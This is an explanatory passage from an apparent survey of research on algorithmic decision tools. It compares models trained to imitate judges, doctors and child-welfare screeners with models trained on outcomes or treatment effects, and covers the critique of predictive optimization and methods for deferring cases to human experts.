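However, the conclusion about noise depends on what counts as a mistake. If a judge released someone who was caring for a sick parent and that person then missed court, the decision would count as a mistake here even if the judge had understood the risk. Noise is also only part of the explanation. The imitation model removes most of the inconsistency but still performs much worse than the outcome model, which used the same facts, so much of the remaining gap must come from how judges usually weigh those facts.

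### A test that gives judges the benefit of the doubt

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, reanalyzed the New York records with a more cautious method. They counted a judge as mistaken only if no combination of private information and views about the harm of jail and of missed court dates could justify the judge's decisions.

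Their method uses differences between judges to put limits on the missing outcomes. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss court. If that judge had released the other 10 too, between 20 and 30 of the 100 would have missed court. The strict judge's defendants are similar, so the same range applies to them. This judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss court, so between 8 and 18 of the 30 detained (27% to 60%) would have missed court if released. The range is wide, but the method doesn't assume that detained people resemble released ones.

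A judge who predicts accurately should release people below some level of risk and detain people above it. Suppose a judge releases some defendants from the riskiest tenth, and half of those released miss court. The same judge detains some defendants from the safest tenth, and at most 30% of those detained would have missed court. No single cutoff fits both choices, whatever the judge learned in the courtroom. Rambachan and Ludwig tested the 25 judges with the most cases for such inconsistencies, letting the cutoff vary with a defendant's race and age, or with race and the seriousness of the charge.

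Rambachan and Ludwig found that at least 20% of the judges failed after a correction for the number of tests, and about half failed without it. The remaining judges may also make mistakes, since judges pass if their decisions could conceivably be justified. Where the estimates were precise enough to tell, the judges who failed treated the safest and the riskiest defendants too much alike. The largest inconsistencies were all in the top two or bottom two tenths of predicted risk.

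They also estimated what would happen if a statistical rule replaced the judges who failed. The rule did better than the judges under most assumptions about how bad an unnecessary detention is. But for a range of intermediate values, it did no better than the judges, or did worse, under the least favourable result consistent with the data. One reason may be that replacing a judge completely also discards the judge's sound decisions about defendants in the middle of the risk range. These results qualify the larger gains in the original simulation. They support using an outcome model to warn judges about defendants at the extremes more clearly than using it to rank everyone.

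The records end in 2013, and New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so today's judges may make different mistakes.

### Testing for heart attacks

Doctors in an emergency department face a similar problem when they decide whom to test for a blocked artery in the heart. A missed blockage can kill, but the definitive test involves threading an instrument into the arteries, costs tens of thousands of dollars and carries risks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to one large hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict test results from what was on record when the doctor decided, and used the rest to look for doctors' mistakes.

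Results were available for the patients whom doctors did test. Testing them cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which looked like reasonable value. But when Mullainathan and Obermeyer grouped the patients by predicted risk, they found that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, which means doctors were testing many people who predictably had little to gain.

The untested patients had no test results, which is the selective labels problem again. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead looked at patients' health over the next 30 days, which the records contain whether or not a patient was tested. Untested patients with a high predicted risk had serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which clinical guidelines call for testing, and a third of these events were fatal.

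Many of these patients had not even had an electrocardiogram, a cheap and harmless recording of the heart's activity that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of a heart problem. So it seems that doctors had not considered heart problems in these patients, rather than decided against testing them for a good reason, such as frailty that ruled out treatment.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer then used differences between shifts, much as the bail study used differences between judges. Some shifts have higher testing rates than others, and patients don't choose which one they arrive in. Across all patients, arriving during a shift with a higher testing rate made no significant difference to health. For patients with a high predicted risk, arriving during the shifts with the highest testing rates lowered the death rate over the next year by 2.5 percentage points, or 32%. This is stronger evidence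 than the bail simulation because it rests on actual tests and recorded deaths.

The study also shows why the outcome model's scores need such checks. For some patients, the researchers had electrocardiogram readings that the original model did not use. Adding them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, and for all of the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. The original model had overestimated the risk because it lacked information that the doctors could see. Even with that information, the doctors still missed patients who needed testing. Estimates of how many they missed range widely, from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number of patients currently tested.

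At this hospital, the model that best predicted whom doctors tested was simpler than the one that best predicted test results. Doctors gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. An imitation model would have made their testing more consistent, but it would still have recommended too many tests for people with chest pain and too few for people with less obvious signs of risk.

### Knee pain that radiologists' grades miss

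An outcome model can also pick up something experts have no category for. Radiologists use standard scales to grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and one possible explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress.

In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested this on 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Black patients were in severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for patients overall. The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine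 learning in pain research*.

The difference in average pain between Black and other patients was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Comparing only patients with the same radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, while comparing patients with the same neural network score reduced it by 43%. Since the network used only the X-rays, much of the unexplained pain seems to come from something in the knee that is visible in the image but missing from the standard grades. Slides on the study, published by the National Academies, report similar results for income and education. The network's score explained 2.0 times as much of the income gap as the grades did, and 3.6 times as much of the education gap.

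If the researchers had trained the network to reproduce radiologists' grades, even a perfect copy would have explained only 9% of the gap. Severity helps determine who qualifies for surgery. According to the slides, among patients in severe pain, using the network's score instead of the radiologist's grade would double the share of Black patients' knees that are eligible.

Although reported pain doesn't follow a decision the way a missed court date does, it serves the same purpose here because it comes from the patient and not from the expert whose judgement is in question. The study also avoids the selective-labels problem, since participants reported their pain whatever a doctor had decided. But more than half of the gap remains unexplained, and the result concerns what an X-ray contains, not whether patients would be better off if surgeons used the score.

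Mullainathan co-wrote the bail, heart and knee studies, and Ludwig co-wrote both New York papers. The evidence covers quite different decisions, but much of it comes from one circle of researchers, who look for settings where an outcome is well recorded.

### Comparing the two targets directly

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, compared the two kinds of model on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. The outcome was whether the county would offer services to a family if it investigated. They measured each model's mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 if services were offered, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

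Coston and colleagues mainly wanted to improve outcome models. The usual approach is to train on the calls that screeners sent for investigation, using only the facts the tool will have when it runs. This gives biased predictions if screeners also acted on what the caller said. Coston and colleagues had records of the allegations in each call, so they first trained a model that used them. They then trained a simpler model, which did not use the allegations, to reproduce the first model's predictions for all families, including those never investigated. A refined version also corrects for how likely each call was to be investigated. The method assumes that the records contain everything relevant that screeners acted on, and that every kind of family had some chance of being investigated. The second assumption fails for family C, which had no such chance.

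The usual outcome model had an error of 0.290, and the refined version 0.248. An imitation model trained on past screening decisions had an error of 0.321, even though its inputs also included the allegations.

Coston and colleagues say that this is unsurprising, because they scored all the models against the outcome that only some of them had been trained to predict. The measure also penalises an imitation model because its scores estimate a different probability. Suppose that screeners investigate 80% of calls about a certain kind of family, and that half of these families would be offered services. An imitation score of 0.80 may be exactly right as a prediction of what screeners do. As a prediction of services, it has an expected squared error of 0.34, while a score of 0.50 has an error of 0.25. The measure would penalise the imitation model in this way even if it ranked every family correctly,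 and a screener with limited time mainly needs the ranking.

The outcome models did not perform well either. Giving every family a probability of 0.50 would produce an error of 0.25, which is lower than the usual outcome model's error and only slightly higher than the refined model's.

Coston and colleagues recommend training on later outcomes when the goal is related to such an outcome. That condition matters because an outcome that is easy to record may be a poor guide to the goal, as health costs are to medical need. Results from Allegheny County show how much the choice of outcome matters. Models trained to predict services had a lower error on services than the imitation model did, but De-Arteaga and colleagues' outcome model, which was trained on removals, was worse than their imitation model at finding families later offered services.

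## The case for predicting the effect of an action, or not scoring people at all

Some researchers argue that imitation models and outcome models both predict the wrong thing. Someone deciding whether to act needs to know what acting would change, and neither kind of model estimates that. Even a model that predicted every removal correctly would not show whether a visit would help a given child.

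*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two decisions. A forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because everyone already knows what an umbrella does and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how much better the patient would do with it than without it, which can't be learned from a forecast of how ill the patient will become.

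### Outcomes with and without action

Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have if the decision-maker acted, and Y(0) for the outcome without action. The treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). For any one person, the records show only one of the two outcomes, so researchers estimate the average effect among people with the same recorded facts:

effect(X) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

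Suppose a school has 100 tutoring places and three groups of 100 students. The numbers are invented, but the idea of a student who is likely to leave because of a move to another city comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023).

| Group | Dropouts without tutoring | Dropouts with tutoring | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to move away | 60 | 58 | 2 |
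| Failing mathematics | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Doing well | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The school prevents 2 dropouts if it gives the places to the students at highest risk, and 20 if it gives them to the students who would gain most.

An ordinary outcome model may not even get the risks right. Suppose the school has already been tutoring 90 of the 100 students who are failing mathematics, and its records show 18 dropouts among those 90 and 4 among the other 10. A model trained on these records gives the group a risk of 0.22. If the school stopped the tutoring because of that figure, 40 of the 100 would drop out. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which a hospital algorithm learned that patients with asthma had a low risk of readmission. Their risk was low because doctors tended to send them to intensive care.

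The Allegheny tool avoids this mistake because its developers specified the action. It predicts removal if the county investigates, which is Y(1). But removal would be a strange outcome for measuring the effect of an investigation. The county doesn't remove children without investigating, so Y(0) is close to zero by definition, and the measured effect would just be that investigating makes removal possible. To find out whether investigations protect children, we would need an outcome that somebody records whether or not the county investigates, such as hospital treatment for an injury.

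Some decisions don't depend on the effect alone. As Coston and colleagues point out, a lender mainly needs to know the chance of default under the terms it can offer. A doctor might recommend a risky operation to only one of two patients who would gain equally from it, because the other has a good chance of recovering without it.

### Estimating an effect from past cases

The most reliable way to estimate an action's effect is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets help. Without a trial, researchers can fit one model to past cases where people acted and another to cases where they didn't. The difference between the two models' predictions for a new case is the estimated effect of acting.

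Liu and colleagues set out what predicting the effect of an action requires. Helping one person must not change another's outcome, as it would if tutoring took teachers away from other students. Every kind of person must have had some chance of receiving each decision, which rules out family C. The records must also contain every fact that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Private information violates the last condition. Suppose 100 calls come in about families with identical records, and in 40 of them the caller describes something alarming. If the county investigated all 100, it would offer services to 30 of those 40 families and 15 of the other 60, so the right prediction for a family with this record is 0.45. But the screeners heard the calls, and sent investigators to 36 of the alarming cases and only 12 of the others. The county offered services to 27 of the 36 and 3 of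 the 12. A model that uses only the record and is trained on the investigated calls would predict 30/48, or about 0.63.

The two-stage method of Coston and colleagues corrects this if someone wrote down what the callers said. The first model uses both the record and the allegations, and learns 27/36 = 0.75 for alarming calls and 3/12 = 0.25 for the rest. Its average prediction over all 100 calls is 0.45. A second, simpler model learns to predict this average from the record alone.

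The refined version guards against mistakes in the first model. It also estimates π, the probability that screeners investigate a call given the record and the allegations, and it replaces the first model's prediction μ for each call with

μ + (D/π)(Y − μ)

where D is 1 if screeners sent an investigator and 0 if they didn't. Suppose the first model wrongly predicts 0.65 for alarming calls. It then expects 23.4 offers of services among the 36 investigated families, which is 3.6 too few. Dividing by π = 0.9 turns this into a shortfall of 4 among all 40 calls, and adding it back raises the average from 0.65 to the correct 0.75. If μ is right, on the other hand, the differences Y − μ average out to zero and errors in π do little harm. The error that remains depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is small if either model is accurate.

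In one of Coston and colleagues' simulations, the usual method had a mean squared error of 16.6, the simple two-stage method 12.3 and the refined version 11.1. On the Allegheny calls, the refinement made almost no difference (0.248 against 0.249). In simulations where private information had little influence, the usual method did about as well as the others and sometimes better.

The procedure above predicts the outcome under one decision. Repeating it for the other decision and subtracting one prediction from the other gives an estimate of the effect, but only if outcomes were recorded under both decisions.

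The method also needs the private information to be on file when developers train the model. Allegheny County had recorded the allegations, although its software couldn't process them during a call. But nobody records a judge's impression of a defendant's manner. Where such impressions affected past decisions, more data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

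### When ranking by risk is good enough

A wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, give the example of a firm that will send an offer to any customer if doing so would raise their chance of buying by at least one percentage point. If the true increase is 5 points and a biased model estimates 12, the firm still sends the offer, as it would with the correct estimate.

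They argue that ranking people by predicted outcome can work well when outcomes and effects are correlated, when outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and when the user only needs a ranking. They tested this on data from nearly 14 million users of the advertising platform Criteo, which had shown an advertisement to a random 85% of them. One model estimated how much the advertisement raised each user's chance of converting, meaning responding as the advertiser wanted. The other predicted who would convert without seeing the advertisement, and was trained only on the 15% who hadn't been shown it. Although the effect model had more than six times as much training data, targeting users with the outcome model produced at least as many conversions for any given cost.

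Jailing defendants to stop them missing court is an even simpler case. Someone in jail can't miss a court date, so detention prevents every missed date that would otherwise have happened. On this one outcome, ranking defendants by risk in the New York bail study also ranked them by the effect of detention. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from Los Angeles, where researchers predict who will become homeless so that the county can offer them cash. If the money nearly always keeps people housed, those at highest risk also benefit most.

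But the people at highest risk are often not the ones an action helps most. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study of a programme that required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted they would stay on benefits for a long time. The model predicted time on benefits better than earlier models had, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, officials used risk scores to recommend supervision for some defendants awaiting trial. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates slightly more for riskier defendants, but that its effect also differed considerably by race. Choosing defendants by how much supervision would help them would therefore have selected a different group.

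An agency can't tell which of these situations it is in from risk scores alone. It needs at least a rough measure of effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost note that comparing ways of choosing people in a trial usually takes far less data than training a model to predict effects, so an agency could run a small trial to check whether its risk scores are good enough.

An agency may also want to help the worst-off even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept this as a reason to rank people by risk, but want agencies to defend it as a moral choice rather than assume it is also the most efficient one.

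### Against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that agencies usually shouldn't score people this way at all. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict an individual's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. This covers outcome models but not imitation models. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including the Allegheny tool. They make seven objections:

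1. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
2. The recorded target differs from what decision-makers care about.
3. The training data rarely match the people whom the tool will score.
4. Nobody can predict individual social outcomes very accurately.
5. Adjusting an algorithm can't fix unequal performance between groups, because it leaves the underlying inequality in place.
6. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the time and money that the tool was supposed to save.
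7. People change their behaviour to get better scores.

The first objection is that predicting an outcome is not enough to choose the right intervention. People with the same score may need different things. A child may get a high Allegheny score because the family is poor or because somebody is abusing the child, and material help could solve the first problem but not the second. Decisions can also change the outcome that the model predicts. For example, a high risk score can lead to higher bail, which can make reoffending more likely. Finally, making the best choice about each person separately may not produce the best result overall. A firm that hires only the people with the highest predicted sales may end up with staff who treat customers and one another badly.

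Prediction can also narrow the options that people consider. The bail study was about whom judges should jail to prevent missed court dates. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that defendants miss fewer court dates when they are reminded of them. A better ranking of whom to jail wouldn't lead anyone to this cheaper and less harmful solution.

Wang and colleagues also doubt that umbrella problems are common. The umbrella example comes from a 2015 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, whose main real case was hip and knee replacement. They proposed predicting which patients would die within a year of surgery, too soon to benefit much. They estimated that giving the places of the riskiest 10% to other patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four people would wait for every futile operation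 avoided, and that the model does not account for how much each patient would gain. They concede that their objection would be weaker if hospitals used the model only for the riskiest 1%.

They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, and offer 27 questions for developers to answer. As alternatives, they suggest making the resource less scarce, drawing lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or using simple categories. The United States used categories for the first COVID-19 vaccines, giving priority to groups such as health workers and older people. People could understand the rules, argue about them and work out when their turn would come.

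The evidence that all seven objections apply to every system is uneven. Wang and colleagues had only partial or circumstantial evidence for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and objection, and they attribute this partly to companies' secrecy. Their argument is also about systems that make decisions, and they say it applies less strongly where a person treats the score as one factor among several. Allegheny County intends screeners to use its tool in this way.

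### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Ranking schools instead of students falls outside the definition of predictive optimization, because no student gets a score. A study in Wisconsin compared the two approaches. Since 2012 the state has predicted whether each student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the student and the school. School staff see each student labeled as low, moderate or high risk, and the state advises them to help the high-risk students first.

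*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The system ranked them well. Nearly 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and under 70% of those labeled high risk. The ranking was less fair between groups. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the system predicted a chance of about 35% for white students and about 60% for other students, so a school starting with the students at highest predicted risk would reach the white students first.

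Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing students on either side of the cutoff between high and moderate risk. The software labels a student high-risk if the upper end of the predicted chance of graduating is below 78.5%. Students just above and below this cutoff are almost identical, so a jump in graduation rates there should be the effect of the label. The researchers estimated that labeling a student high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). An increase of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The method covers only students near the cutoff, and it compares the two labels with each other, so it doesn't measure the effect of having the system.

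Perdomo and colleagues then trained one model on all the available facts and another only on facts about schools and districts. They tested both on about 40,000 other students and looked at the 11% each model ranked least likely to graduate. In the full model's group, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group. Suppose some form of help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate. Helping 1,000 students from either group would produce 50 more graduates, so the more accurate ranking would have no advantage.

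That argument assumes that everyone in both groups would benefit equally, an assumption that supporters of effect models reject. Perdomo and colleagues point out that dropout warning systems already depend on it. The students chosen by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help, but nobody measured this. School-level targeting also misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the test students were not flagged by the school-level model even though the full model put their chance of graduating below 90%.

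Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data from entire schools or districts was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state can give a school smaller classes or better buildings, options it would not find in a list of individual students. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. The approach works in Wisconsin because its districts are so segregated, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against assuming the same of places like New York City.

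The study suggests that individual scores added little in Wisconsin, but it is weaker evidence that such scores can't help. Schools may have known which students to help but had nothing effective to offer them. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, by contrast, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, according to Liu and colleagues. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

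### Evaluating a tool as a policy

Liu and colleagues want agencies to judge prediction tools through evaluations of this kind. The 35 coauthors include Coston, Guerdan, Perdomo and all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, but their joint proposal is less absolute than that paper because it accepts that prediction is sometimes enough. They mainly argue that installing a tool changes an agency's policy, so the agency should evaluate it as it would any other policy change.

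Under this proposal, an agency would agree on its goals before looking at what its database contains. It would then work out how a score is supposed to change decisions and how those decisions are supposed to change people's lives, and choose a prediction target that fits this plan. After introducing the tool, it would measure the effect on decisions and on people's lives, with a randomised trial where possible. In Allegheny County, this would mean comparing what happened to children when screeners had the score and when they didn't. Accuracy on old cases doesn't show whether the tool helps children, because screeners might ignore an accurate score or have no useful way to act on it.

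The agency would also compare the tool with what it would otherwise use, such as written rules or staff judgement, and with other ways to spend the money. If only a few people can get help, paying for more places may achieve more than choosing the recipients better.

In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues make a similar argument about public agencies. Their example is an employment office that wants to assign people to job programmes, and whose records reflect its past decisions about who attended which. They recommend choosing the kind of model based on how the quantity it estimates relates to the office's goal.

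### Replies

Defenders of outcome models can reply that effects are much harder to estimate than risks. Suppose a school has records for 400 similar students, about 30% of whom drop out. It can estimate their dropout rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. If half of them had tutoring, the margin of error for the difference in dropout rate between the two halves is about 9 points, and halving that margin would take four times as many students. The school might well miss a real effect of 5 points, although it could easily tell these students from a group with a 5% dropout rate. Social programmes often have effects close to zero, and differences in effect between groups are even harder to detect.

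Estimated effects are also harder to check, because no record shows how the same student fares both with and without the intervention. A randomized trial can measure the average effect across a group, but it takes time, and a county could hardly decide at random how to respond to alarming calls. It could more easily do so for borderline calls, where screeners already disagree.

Even a good effect model may change nothing if people don't use it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers access to a tool that recommended the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

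Another reply is that without a score, Allegheny County would go back to relying on its screeners' judgement, and the bail and heart studies found large, systematic errors in the judgement of experienced professionals. The screeners have to decide on thousands of discretionary calls a year with or without a prediction, and drawing lots would be hard to defend when a child may be in danger. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy and biased, and that organised groups can get officials to write rules that favour their members. They also allow that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. But they place the burden of proof on the tool's developers, while existing practice has often never had to pass a test.

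## The case for training the tool to add to its user

In Allegheny County, the screener hears the call and also sees the score, and the decision that matters to a child draws on both. Under the three positions so far, builders seek the best prediction without considering the user. People who hold the fourth position want builders to choose whatever training leads to the best decisions by the user and tool together. Builders might train a model on past human decisions for some cases and on outcomes for others, or let it do badly on cases that its user handles well.

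### Combining decisions and outcomes in one label

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' decision as the label where experts agree, and the recorded outcome everywhere else. Finding out where they agree is hard, because the records usually hold only one expert's decision on each case.

The argument starts with a model trained to imitate past decisions. Suppose it gives a 97% chance that screeners would investigate a family with a certain record. If the model is well calibrated, screeners did investigate nearly all such families. This would show that screeners agree if calls reached them at random, but someone who works nights or weekends gets different calls. A confident prediction may only reflect the habits of the one person who takes most calls of that kind.

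To check for this, De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate how each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more in training. They use influence functions, a statistical method that approximates the answer without retraining the model. The influence of screener h on the prediction for a family with record x is

I_h(x) = −(1/n_h) · ∇P(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇L_i

The sum covers the n_h calls that screener h handled. Each ∇L_i describes how the model's error on call i changes with the model's weights, and the minus sign gives the direction that would reduce the error. H measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights, so multiplying by its inverse gives how far the weights would move. ∇P(x) converts that movement into a change in the predicted probability.

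A call counts as consistent if the prediction is within 0.05 of the actual decision and the influence results look safe. They look safe if no screener has more than a negligible influence, or if the influence is spread over several screeners and most of it (at least 80% for the Allegheny data) pushes towards the predicted decision.

The rule has odd effects on the three invented families. Screeners investigated 80 of 100 families like family A, which is below 95%, so these calls would keep their outcome labels and family A would still rank low. Calls like family B's would also keep their outcome labels. Only calls like family C's would get a new label. Screeners closed all of them, so the combined label would be "do not investigate".

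De-Arteaga and colleagues see this as a way to learn something about families whose outcomes nobody observes. The method is only as good as the screeners' reasons for closing the calls. A cautious agency could accept consistent decisions to investigate as labels and ignore consistent decisions not to, but then family C would again have no label.

Combined labels can add experts' aims to an outcome model, but they can't add private information, such as what experts hear on the telephone. If a model can predict a decision almost perfectly from the record, then whatever the caller said made little difference to that decision.

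### When combining helps

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels are at least as close to the decision goal as the outcome labels if

P(D = Y* | consistent) ≥ P(Y = Y* | consistent)

In words, among the consistent cases, the experts' decision must match the goal at least as often as the recorded outcome does.

Suppose screeners investigated 1,000 consistent calls, and the county removed 50 of the children, all of whom were at risk. If 600 of the 1,000 children were at risk, the decision label is right 600 times. The removal label is right for the 50 who were removed and the 400 who were safe, or 450 times, so combining the labels improves accuracy. If only 300 were at risk, the decision label is right 300 times and the removal label 750 times, so combining them reduces accuracy.

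Nobody can check the condition with the agency's data, because the data doesn't include Y*. De-Arteaga and colleagues say so, and leave the choice to people who know the field.

They tested the method on emergency patients, using real vital signs but invented experts and labels. Patients needed priority if they would be admitted to hospital, were over 65 or were in severe pain. The outcome label recorded only admission. Accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

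| How the 20 simulated experts behave | Outcome model | Imitation model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about one group of patients, accurate on the rest | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Usually wrong about that group, accurate on the rest | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of women | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
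| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

In the second row, the experts were so often wrong about one group that copying them was worse than guessing, but the combined model still gained from their decisions about everyone else. The gain is less surprising given that De-Arteaga and colleagues built the first two simulations so that the experts were right wherever they were consistent.

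The last two rows matter more for an agency. The method filters out a bias that affects 80% of women because decisions about women then vary too much to count as consistent. In the most extreme case, where the bias affects every woman, the decisions pass the consistency test and the combined model learns the bias.

One warning sign is a large change in the share of each group that the model selects. In the last row, the gap between the shares of women and men selected shifted by 59 percentage points when the combined labels replaced the outcome labels. But the gap also shifted by 10 to 21 points in simulations where combining the labels did no harm.

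The influence check seems to work. In another simulation, one expert saw 95% of the women and turned them all away. The combined model scored about 0.80 with the check and 0.60 when De-Arteaga and colleagues relaxed it almost completely.

### The test on Allegheny calls

The test on real data used the 46,544 calls described earlier, all from before the county introduced its tool. The outcome model and the combined model were not given two facts from the county's files: whether the investigator substantiated the allegations, and whether the county offered the family services. De-Arteaga and colleagues used both to check whether the models identified children at risk whom the county never removed.

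The imitation model was better at finding substantiated cases and families who were offered services, while the outcome model was better at finding removals. The combined model came close to the outcome model on removals and did considerably better on the other two measures. With a looser definition of consistency, the model found more families in need of services and fewer removals, so an agency could adjust the balance between the two.

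This is the best evidence that builders don't have to choose between predicting decisions and predicting outcomes, but it is limited because workers in the same agency decide what is substantiated and who gets services, and they may miss the same things as the screeners. Combining the two made little difference to the racial mix of high-scoring calls. In the highest-scoring quarter, about 50% of calls involved a Black child under the combined model, 49% under the outcome model and 52% under the imitation model, compared with 40% of all calls.

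### Handing cases over

Training on combined labels produces one model that scores every case, whereas with deferral the tool handles some cases and leaves the rest to the person.

In rejection learning, an older approach, the software hands a case to a person whenever its own prediction is too uncertain. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) point out in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores how accurate the person is. They imagine a model that is bad at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment. Passing those patients to a doctor makes sense only if the doctor is better at detecting it. If the doctor is even worse, the model should make the prediction, even though it is uncertain.

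Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the errors of the whole team. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the simplest version as

team error = E[(1 − r)·1(h ≠ Y) + r·1(D ≠ Y)]

Here h is the model's answer, D is the person's, and r is 1 if the software hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. The expression 1(h ≠ Y) equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The team's error is smallest if the software hands a case over whenever

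P(D = Y | X) ≥ max P(Y = y | X)

The left side is the chance that the person is right about a case with this record. It includes the benefit of private information, averaged over everything the person might learn. The right side is the chance that the model's best answer is right.

Standard training can't minimise a count of errors directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag solve this by treating "hand over" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total of 1 among all the answers, and training minimises

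−log p(Y) − 1(D = Y)·log p(hand over)

The first term rewards the model for favouring the true answer, and the second rewards it for handing over cases that the person got right. If q is the person's chance of being right, the best possible model assigns a share of P(Y = y | X)/(1 + q) to each answer y and q/(1 + q) to handing over. Suppose the true answer is "yes" with probability 0.7 and the person is right 90% of the time. The shares are then 0.37 for "yes", 0.16 for "no" and 0.47 for handing over. Handing over has the largest share, so the case goes to the person, as the rule requires.

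De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a different test for deferral. Their tool would give no score for families about whom experts decide consistently, whether or not those decisions match the recorded outcome. Withholding the score might keep experts from treating it as confirmation of what they already believe.

### A less accurate model in a better team

The approach described so far adds a handover rule to any good model. A bolder proposal is to change what the model itself is good at.

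In a made-up example, a hotline gets 100 calls, and we know the right decision for each. The screener does well on the 60 in which the caller explains the problem clearly, but badly on the other 40, which concern families with long, tangled records. We train one model to be as accurate as possible on all 100 calls, and a second mainly to be accurate on those 40.

| | Clear calls (60) | Tangled records (40) | All 100 |
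|---|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 57 right | 24 right | 81 |
| General model alone | 54 right | 28 right | 82 |
| Specialist model alone | 36 right | 36 right | 72 |
| Screener with general model | 57 right | 28 right | 85 |
| Screener with specialist model | 57 right | 36 right | 93 |

With either model, the rule gives the clear calls to the screener and the tangled records to the software. Working alone, the specialist gets 10 fewer calls right than the general model, but the team gets 8 more right with the specialist. The specialist's mistakes on clear calls don't affect the team's results because the screener makes those calls.

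Training a model to specialise in the cases its user gets wrong helps only when the model is too simple to fit every case or has too few past cases to learn from. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which a model must use one straight line to separate two answers, and the cases fall into two groups. No line works for both groups, so a model trained on all the cases does badly on both. If the expert already handles the larger group perfectly, the line should fit the smaller one.

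### Results from training for the team

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They simulated a typical person by drawing from the answers that about 50 people had given for each picture. This simulated person was right 95.2% of the time. The model answered about half of the pictures and left the rest to the person, and together they were right 96.3% of the time. When the researchers trained the model and a predictor of the person's errors separately, the combined accuracy was only 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

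*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) compares two ways of training software that decides when to ask a person, with a penalty for asking. The usual method trains an accurate model first and then decides when to ask. The alternative trains the model and the decision about when to ask together, to improve the team's performance. The comparison used real people's answers from two tasks. Volunteers sorted images of galaxies into five types, and pathologists working under time pressure looked for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes.

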